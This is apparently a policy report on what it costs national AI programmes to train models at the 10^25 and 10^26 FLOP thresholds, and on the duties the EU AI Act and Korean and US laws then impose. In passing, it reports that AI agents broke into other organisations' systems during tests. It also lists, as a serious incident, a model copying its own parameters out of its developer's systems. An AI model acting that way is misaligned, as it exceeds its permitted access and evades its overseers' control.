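All the costs are calculated, and they cover only the final run, excluding staff, experiments and failed attempts. The B200 rows use the 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second that SK Telecom achieved with that chip. At that speed, the B200 needs a quarter fewer hours than the H100 but costs twice as much per hour, so training on it is more expensive. It would have to sustain about 7.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second to match the H100's cost at Ornn's rates. SK Telecom used only 512 chips, and a better-tuned run might reach that speed, so the B200 costs are more likely too high than too low.

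Utilisation affects cost about as much as the choice of seller does. At the transaction rate, 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs $26 million at 30% of peak speed and $15 million at 50%, the ends of Epoch AI's typical range.

In the second half of 2026, the state is giving each surviving South Korean team support worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), which is close to the price of a 10^25 run. Renting 1,000 B200s for half a year at Ornn's rate would cost almost exactly the same. A 10^26 run would cost 7–12% of South Korea's proposed 2027 GPU budget at the transaction and Ornn rates. In India, it would cost between a fifth and almost half of the IndiaAI Mission's total funds.

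### Where prices are heading

For years, buyers of AI chips got more computation for their money. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the speed of the leading chips will grow about 1.4 times a year and their price 1.0 to 1.2 times a year, which gives about 1.3 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. Earlier work put the figure at 1.4.

But GPU rents rose in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that since January the price of an H100 hour had risen 35%, a B200 hour 120% and an H200 hour 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The B200 run that costs $36 million in the table would have cost about $16 million in January. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a rush to rent cloud chips, set off by demand for Anthropic's coding models and open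 models, and by demand from newly funded AI companies. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year, but GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The first trend describes the cost of buying a chip of a given speed, while rents also depend on current demand. If the shortage eases, rents should fall back towards the hardware trend, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips, already running at three large cloud companies, may help.

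Competition for chips might not ease soon. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic held 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. But a national program could still get enough chips if its government outbid other buyers. A run of 10^26 FLOP in six months needs about 16,700 H100s, roughly 0.1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates were operating at the end of 2025.

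The next table projects the lowest and highest H100 prices above ($20 million and $33 million for 10^25 FLOP) under four assumptions. All the results are calculated.

| Cost per FLOP from late 2026 | 10^25 in late 2028 | 10^25 in late 2030 | 10^26 in late 2028 | 10^26 in late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% a year, as in early 2026 | $34–55 million | $57–93 million | $335–550 million | $566–930 million |
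| Stays flat | $20–33 million | $20–33 million | $198–326 million | $198–326 million |
| Falls 1.3-fold a year | $12–19 million | $7–11 million | $117–193 million | $69–114 million |
| Falls 1.4-fold a year | $10–17 million | $5–8 million | $101–166 million | $52–85 million |

Rents seem unlikely to rise for four more years, since high prices fund more chip production. But a government that budgeted for its 2028 model using the 1.3-fold trend would pay 69% more than it expected if rents stayed the same.

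### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms

"Falling compute costs" can mean three different developments, and only two of them bring a program closer to a legal threshold.

Cheaper chips alone would bring national programs to these thresholds slowly. SK Telecom planned its first model at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it spent the same amount each year and compute per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year, it would need more than five years to reach 10^25 FLOP and fourteen to reach 10^26. Sarvam, which started lower, would need ten years to reach 10^25.

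Bigger budgets work much faster. According to Epoch AI, spending on the hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, and the compute of the largest runs about 4.6-fold. At that pace SK Telecom would pass 10^25 in less than a year and 10^26 in two and a half. Few national programs have grown like that, but South Korea's proposed GPU budget for 2027 is about 32 times the value of its support for the three teams in the second half of 2026. (The comparison flatters the new budget, which would buy chips outright, while the current support is the value of using them for six months.)

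Better algorithms let a laboratory reach a given ability with fewer FLOP. Epoch AI cites estimates that the FLOP required fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, and even the lowest estimate is faster than the hardware trend. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take between 0.4 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A Korean team that never trained with more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP would match a 2026 model of 10^25 FLOP within one to three years, while staying well below the European threshold.

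Whether a program crosses these thresholds depends on its goal. The computation needed for a specific ability, such as good conversation in India's languages, falls every year as algorithms improve. A program trying to keep pace with the best foreign models doesn't benefit in the same way, because the leading laboratories also use better algorithms and spend more. South Korea is in this position because it aims for 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. Falcon and Sarvam are closer to pursuing specific abilities.

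### What a middle-income country would pay

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train a national model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and about the scale of South Korea's models. On H100s, the run would cost $8 million if it lasted 150 days and $14 million if it lasted 90. On older A100s, it would cost $19 million to $32 million, because a country would need over six times as many chips. Almost all of the cost is hardware, and electricity never exceeds $0.4 million.

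The result depends on an optimistic training speed. The study assumes that training reaches 55% of the H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That is nearly three times SK Telecom's planning figure. Epoch AI treats 50% of the 16-bit peak as equivalent to 25% of the 8-bit peak, less than half the share the study assumes. At SK Telecom's speed, the cost would be $24 million to $40 million. The Brazilian totals also look too low, since they almost equal the Mexican ones even though the study applies a 16% import duty to Brazil.

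Malagon and colleagues deliberately priced a model well below the frontier, so they did not estimate the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Scaling their totals up to that level gives $28 million to $46 million at the training speed they assumed and $80 million to $130 million at SK Telecom's. They set a ceiling of $52 million on what a government like Brazil's or Mexico's could spend, based on the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet project. At their assumed speed, either country could buy enough hardware to cross the European threshold within that ceiling. At SK Telecom's speed, neither could, though either could rent the chips for $20 million to $33 million.

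They also advise governments with few chips to train for longer. Longer runs can also bring small clusters to the compute thresholds. For example, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 300 days.

### How many models will cross

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds. Both used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

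In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning start from the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divide that share among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017–2023, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total, and Kumar and Manning assume this pattern continues. Because the largest model's share of each year's training compute is uncertain, they vary it between about 5% and 50%. They run the projection 1,000 times and report the middle 90% of the results.

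Epoch AI first projects the compute of the largest training run from spending on it, the price-performance of chips and the length of training. It then estimates the compute of other models from how they have historically been distributed below the largest run. In the median scenario, the hardware for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

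| Date | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| End of 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario. Epoch also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model.

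Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025, is a partial check on Kumar and Manning's model. Their median was 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is about what the model would predict for mid-2025. The higher threshold is harder to check. Only two entries have a numerical estimate above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and eight entries have no number. Epoch's researchers could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded 10^25. They also note that frontier developers publish fewer training details than they used to, so later counts will rely more on guesses from benchmark scores, which are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

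Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test shows that it describes those years, not that it can forecast later ones.

Neither group says how many of the forecast models will come from middle powers, but the developers' names on Epoch's list allow a rough count. Of the 33 models, 26 come from American companies, four from Chinese companies, two from the French company Mistral, and one, Metabrain, from Saudi Aramco. Metabrain and the first Mistral model on the list both have low-precision estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

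If one in 33 models continued to come from the four countries, Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2028 would imply three to nine models from those countries. That share is unreliable because it rests on a single doubtful entry, and it could easily be too low. Kumar and Manning expect about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, but only about 15 new models a year, a nearly constant number, within a factor of ten of the largest training run. About two-thirds of the 2028 models would therefore come from developers well behind the frontier, as national programs are. Epoch's database also tends to miss such models. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but classed only 156 as notable.

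At 10^26 the list gives no help, because neither of the two models with estimates above that level comes from a middle power.

### Dates for the four programs

The dates below come from two calculations. In the "same budget" calculation, a program keeps spending what its largest well-documented run cost, and hardware improves 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. In the "announced growth" calculation, the program gets the chips or builds the larger models that its government or company has talked about, and someone uses the chips for one large run. The dates leave out programs that start from a foreign model's weights. Those programs could exceed a threshold at once if the law counts the compute used to train the foreign model.

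| Program | Starting point (FLOP) | 10^25, same budget | 10^25, announced growth | 10^26, same budget | 10^26, announced growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.5 × 10^24, SK Telecom's budget | 2030–2031 | late 2027–2028 | 2037–2040 | 2028–2030 |
| India | 7.4 × 10^23, calculated | 2033–2036 | 2028–2030 | 2040–2045 | 2030–2034 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.3 × 10^24, calculated | 2027 | 2027–2028 | 2034–2036 | 2028–2030 |
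| Saudi Arabia | 2.9 × 10^24, calculated for an assumed dense model | 2028–2030 | 2028–2029 | 2035–2038 | 2028–2030 |

South Korea is the most likely to cross the thresholds, because it is the only one of the four whose government has asked its legislature for money to build a frontier-class model. The dates depend on the National Assembly passing most of the GPU budget in December 2026 and the chips arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Almost any division of the chips would then allow a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but if the ministry shares them among many companies, the date for 10^26 moves into the 2030s.

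India could cross 10^25 FLOP sooner than the table suggests. Sarvam already has enough chips, so a decision in early 2027 could produce a model that year. Its past pace suggests a later crossing, though. If each new generation of its models repeats the 4.3-fold growth in active parameters and trains on 16 trillion tokens, with one or two years between generations, the second generation from now would pass 10^25 and the fourth would pass 10^26. The fourth would use about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP and cost roughly $235 million to $390 million even in 2030, assuming costs fall 1.3-fold a year. Spending that much is hard to imagine without a much larger IndiaAI Mission.

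The UAE is closest to the thresholds because of MBZUAI's K2-V2. If the university keeps to the design and budget of its later K2 Horizon flagship, which probably took about a third as much computation as K2-V2, it would not reach 10^25 FLOP until 2031–2033. The dates for 10^26 assume that an Emirati developer gets about a fifth of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and chooses to use it for training. No Emirati developer has announced such a run.

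Saudi Arabia crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 if Epoch's estimate for Metabrain is right. If not, the next candidate is HUMAIN. The dates depend on HUMAIN installing its planned first 18,000 chips by 2028 and using them to train its own large model from scratch.

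## What European law requires of models above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes an open-weight model of the size South Korea, India and the Emirates train today has two main duties, which are to adopt a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training data. If the model passes 10^25 FLOP, the exemptions for open-weight models no longer apply, and the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack.

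Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, could end up on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Training its larger model, Sarvam 105B, took about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated from published figures. A successor two generations later would take about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that each generation has 4.3 times as many active parameters as the last and trains on 16 trillion tokens.

### When the Act applies to an Indian company

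The Act can apply to Sarvam even though it trained its models in India. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market counts as its provider, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the market by, for example, uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU, selling access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), or building it into a chatbot or phone app that Europeans can use. Sarvam lets anyone download its weights, so it has probably placed both of its models on the EU market. The company that runs the repository is not the provider.

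A model can also enter the EU market as part of another company's product. If a software firm in Singapore built Sarvam's model into a program and sold the program in Germany, the Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market and Sarvam to be its provider, unless Sarvam had clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the Singaporean firm would become the provider.

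Other national programs are harder to place:

- The Commission would usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, so SK Telecom would have the duties for A.X K2, not its partners.
- MBZUAI is a university, and the Act requires a commercial activity. A university that releases a model purely for research has a reasonable argument that it is outside the Act, but the argument weakens if it also offers the model to businesses.
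- Saudi Aramco built Metabrain for its own use. The guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using Metabrain to plan drilling in Saudi Arabia probably would not qualify, but using it to screen job applicants in Europe would.

### What passing 10^23 FLOP means

Developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission treats this threshold as an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose. A model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that can do many different tasks is general-purpose even below it. For example, the speech model that TII launched in October 2026 would fall outside the category if it only transcribes.

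For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so the computation Sarvam used to generate synthetic text doesn't count, although it would count toward the 10^25 threshold. Even without it, both of Sarvam's models exceed 10^23 FLOP, as do Falcon-180B, K2-V2 and the South Korean national models.

### The duties below 10^25 and the open-source exemption

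Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and Article 54 adds one for providers outside the EU. Open-source providers are exempt from three of these five duties.

| Duty | Below 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^25 FLOP, open source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
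| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Open weights alone do not qualify a model for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The developer must also publish information on the model's architecture and use, and may not make money from access to the model itself, though it may sell optional extras such as support or a premium version. Sarvam released its models under the Apache 2.0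 licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution, so it should qualify if it published the required information.

The Act mostly requires an open-source developer in Sarvam's position to produce two documents, a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. These requirements still apply to open-source models because open weights reveal little about the training data. One copyright policy can cover all of a developer's models, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template for the summary.

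The duties applied to Sarvam's models immediately because Sarvam released them in 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Falcon-180B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply and don't have to retrain those models.

### Crossing 10^25, step by step

If Sarvam planned the larger successor and wanted to offer it in Europe, its first duty would come before training. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Because developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. Sarvam would report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it made the estimate. If its estimate were below the threshold, it would have to track the total during training and any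 further development of the model.

Sarvam could argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The obvious argument would be that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Sarvam would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It could not rely on its safety measures, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards address.

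This route matters most to latecomers. The Commission's standard for "the most advanced models" rises as the frontier advances, so by 2029 a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could be far behind the best. In August 2026 the highest-scoring South Korean model, Motif 3, had 75% of the leading model's score on the index the science ministry uses, and a similar gap in 2029 would give a developer a serious case. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, which favours a developer that has only just crossed it.

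The provider has to meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its arguments for an exemption. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. A developer can't count on an exemption when budgeting, and the Commission can reopen the matter if the facts change substantially.

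The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a designated provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. No current national model seems close to qualifying, since none matches the most advanced models.

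Once the Act classifies a model as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run, so risk assessment begins before the model is finished. Serious incidents include cyberattacks on the model and cases where the model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

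Most developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign it has to show by other means that it complies with the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. For a systemic-risk model, signatories also send the Commission a safety framework and a report on the model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

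### Which computation counts

Compute used for post-training and for generating private synthetic data counts toward the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's exclusions resolve some of the doubts about national models.

K2-V2's calculated training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 8.0 × 10^24 if it includes results recomputed to save memory. The Commission says that such recomputation need not count, so the lower figure applies. Adding the 30% error margin raises it to 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below 10^25. Compute used to generate synthetic text that the developer makes public doesn't count either.

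The exclusion for parent models in distillation also applies when the parent is a version of the same model. It therefore probably covers much of the work on the specialist versions that Upstage and Motif trained before combining them, although the base model's training still counts. Auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, are excluded too. Computing with lower-precision numbers does not reduce the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

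A developer who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Modifier becomes the provider above (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 B200 chips |
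|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25, estimated by Epoch AI | 1.3 × 10^25 | 282 days |
| K2-V2 | 6.3 × 10^24, calculated | 2.1 × 10^24 | 47 days |
| A systemic-risk model of unknown compute | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 74 days |
| Any other general-purpose model of unknown compute | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 18 hours |

The limits and times are calculated, and the times assume the 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip that SK Telecom achieved. A Gulf laboratory that fine-tuned Llama for a few days would use far less than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would not have a provider's duties. The limit is much easier to reach for a small model of unknown compute. If Sarvam could not estimate the compute behind Mistral Small, the base of its earlier Sarvam M, less than a day of training on 1,000 chips would have made it a provider.

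Modifiers that become providers have to document only their own changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified model is one too, and the modifier takes on all the Article 55 duties.

The rules are stricter when a developer builds on its own earlier model than when it builds on another developer's. If LG expands K-EXAONE 2.0 again, the compute used to train the existing weights counts in full, with no one-third allowance. A program that wants to stay below the European threshold therefore has a legal reason to build on a foreign model instead of extending its own, even though sovereign AI programs are meant to develop domestic models.

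### Mistral's experience

Mistral, the French AI company, is the best available test of what the duties mean for a developer outside the United States and China. Epoch AI lists two of its models above 10^25 FLOP, Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. Both figures are imprecise outside estimates. Epoch calculated the first from the cost of training and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would fall below the threshold. Epoch based the second estimate on the same cost and price data, along with details of the training cluster and benchmark scores.

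Even if Epoch is right, these two models have not yet had to meet the duties in full. Both were on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to comply. Its newer models do not get this extra time.

In October 2026 Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, with 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. By the usual formula, pre-training would pass 10^25 FLOP if Mistral used more than 34 trillion tokens. That is over twice what K2-V2 used, but it is not implausible, since two of the small models in the Commission's own examples trained on 36 trillion. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 4.4 × 10^24. Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and Euronews published *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) on 29 October. If Mistral's own count is above 10^25, releasing the weights will not exempt the company from any of the duties.

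Mistral has signed the Code of Practice and says that it complies with the Act, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a report from the news agency AFP, Mistral came last of nine AI companies, behind three Chinese ones, in a ranking of how they manage risk. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, publishes the ranking twice a year.

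Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, because the companies that download them decide how to deploy them and can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair, but the Chinese companies ranked above Mistral also publish many open-weight models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Mistral had not answered the institute's questionnaire. This probably lowered its score, since the reviewers rely on public information and what companies tell them.

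The ranking does not measure compliance with the law, but it suggests that a company can sign the Code, say that it complies and still do less on safety than its competitors, at least in what it shows the public. AFP gives no figure for what Mistral spends on compliance. The Act has not stopped Mistral from releasing larger models in Europe, including one after enforcement began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

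The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand information and evaluate models. The Commission can also order a provider to change or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts evaluations and imposes fines. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own staff can see. It can also block a model from the market as an urgent interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in an official EU language. It must submit supporting documents in their original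 language and add a translation if that is not an official EU language, as English is. A South Korean or Saudi company might therefore have as little as three weeks to translate the Korean or Arabic records it relies on.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he has direct knowledge of the process but also an interest in developers taking it seriously. He writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra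 questions on Article 55.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The second set is more relevant to national programs because it does not depend on the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Any developer with a model above 10^23 FLOP on the EU market could have received it, including an open-source developer that had neglected its summary.

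The Commission has not published the list of recipients, so it is unclear whether any South Korean, Indian, Emirati or Saudi developer is on it. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She named no developer from a middle power. Arab48 notes that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

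The Commission has publicly focused on the largest American companies. The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

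### How heavy the duties are

The law places a small burden on developers of open-source models below 10^25 FLOP. The hardest requirement is probably the training summary, since developers have to know and disclose what they trained on. A year after this duty began, more than 30 companies had not published detailed summaries, but that could reflect reluctance as much as cost.

Above 10^25 FLOP, compliance is continuous work that needs staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part of the Code on who manages risk inside a company, which requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A large company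 may already have departments for this, but a start-up would have to hire people or give several of the roles to the same person.

As a rough illustration, suppose that compliance takes a team of ten at $150,000 each per year (both figures are invented). Over three years on the market, the team would cost $4.5 million, or 10–23% of the $20 million to $45 million that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs at autumn 2026 prices. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much, so the same team would add only 1–2%. A developer with several models could also spread the team's cost across them. The calculation leaves out outside evaluators and the computation for testing, which could raise the total considerably. But on these assumptions, a government that can afford the training run could also afford to comply.

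The maximum fine is also harder on small companies. At €15 million, it is more than 3% of annual turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and would be 30% for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code.

The Commission promised particular consideration for providers that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025, so that they could release their models on time. But the promise covered only models that were already trained, in training or planned on that date, so a program that starts planning in 2027 cannot rely on it.

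A developer can also avoid the duties by staying out of the EU, so it never has to spend more on compliance than the European market is worth to it. Sarvam, which builds mainly for Indian languages, would lose little by excluding European users, while SK Telecom, LG or an Emirati company that wants to sell its models abroad would lose more.

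## What South Korean and American state law requires above 10^26 FLOP

South Korea, California, New York and Illinois impose safety duties on developers of models trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. In South Korea, compute is one of three conditions, and the largest fine is 30 million won. The American laws set no other conditions for the model, but most duties apply only to developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If SK Telecom trained such a model and released it worldwide, it would have to meet nearly every American requirement. The start-up Upstage would have to meet only a few, although both companies train on government chips in the same national competition.

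### South Korea's three conditions

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of certain AI models. The duties apply to a model if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute, was built with the most advanced AI technology, and could have a broad and serious impact on people's fundamental rights.

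A model triggers duties under Article 32 only if it meets all three conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a Seoul law firm's guide to the final decree, joins them with "and". BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, reads the decree the same way in one part of its submission (BSA 2026), but writes in another that any AI above 10^26 FLOP will be in scope. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a looser draft notice from September 2025, which covered systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". A notice ranks below the decree, so a model that meets only the compute condition should not trigger those duties.

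On the day the Act took effect, the science ministry called the compute figure one tool for judging future risks, not an absolute standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026). People in the industry told the outlet that more compute does not always mean more danger, and that they did not know how the ministry would weigh its other evidence.

The condition about advanced technology could exempt a national model. A Korean model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 might still trail the best American ones, and its developer could argue that the technology was no longer the most advanced. That argument gets weaker as the model gets better. The government wants models with 95 percent of the performance of the world's best, and a team that reached that target could hardly make the argument. The science ministry also has an interest in the decision, since it funds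 the national models and publishes the criteria that decide which models the duties cover.

### What a covered developer has to do

A developer that meets the three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. A ministry notice is supposed to explain how to do this, but according to BSA it was still a draft in late August 2026.

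The draft requires a developer to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within 7 days of that report, the developer must describe its initial response, and within 15 days it must explain the cause, the scale of the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat. The September 2025 draft had allowed 7 days to report a serious incident. It also required safety results three months after confirmation, within a month of any material change or new risk, and every year after that.

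BSA calls the 24-hour deadline inconsistent with California's, which is generally 15 days from discovery. But California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the two rules are close for the most urgent cases. BSA's complaint about definitions is stronger, because the draft treats an infringement of "fundamental rights" as a possible incident, and in the South Korean constitution those include privacy, property and the freedom to choose an occupation.

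The draft counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning and data preparation. Developers may leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities, but the draft doesn't define the term. The ministry's 2025 draft guidelines offered several ways to measure the total, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs, and the choice of method could matter near the threshold. SK Telecom's planned chip time for its first model came to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while a calculation from the model's design gives 2.0 × 10^24. With forty times the compute, the same proportional gap would put the estimates at 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which meets the compute condition, and 8 × 10^25, which doesn't.

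Under the draft, whoever brings a model into scope through a "substantial modification" also takes on all the Article 32 duties, even if they did not build the original model. If a Korean company downloaded a foreign model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trained it further with 10^25 FLOP, the total would reach 10^26 FLOP. The Korean company could then have to assess risks from the original training without access to the data or the test results, while the foreign developer would have no duties under the article. The EU would not treat the Korean company as the provider, because it added only a ninth of the original compute and the EU threshold is a third.

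As of mid-November 2026, lawyers and companies were still unsure who has which duties under the Act, according to ZDNet Korea.

### Fines and the grace period

South Korean law gives a developer little financial reason to comply. According to Cooley, an American law firm, a developer can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, defying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. By that list, a developer that neglected its safety duties would be fined only if it then ignored an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine, 30 million won, is about a ten-thousandth of the $198 million that the cheapest 10^26 FLOP run would cost at autumn 2026 prices. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which is a much more serious sanction.

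The ministry has also postponed investigations and fines until at least 22 January 2027, except in cases such as deaths or serious violations of human rights, although the duties already apply. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Lee (2026) notes that the government might extend the grace period. She would prefer a phased timetable with higher penalties, because the present maximum is insignificant for medium-sized and large companies.

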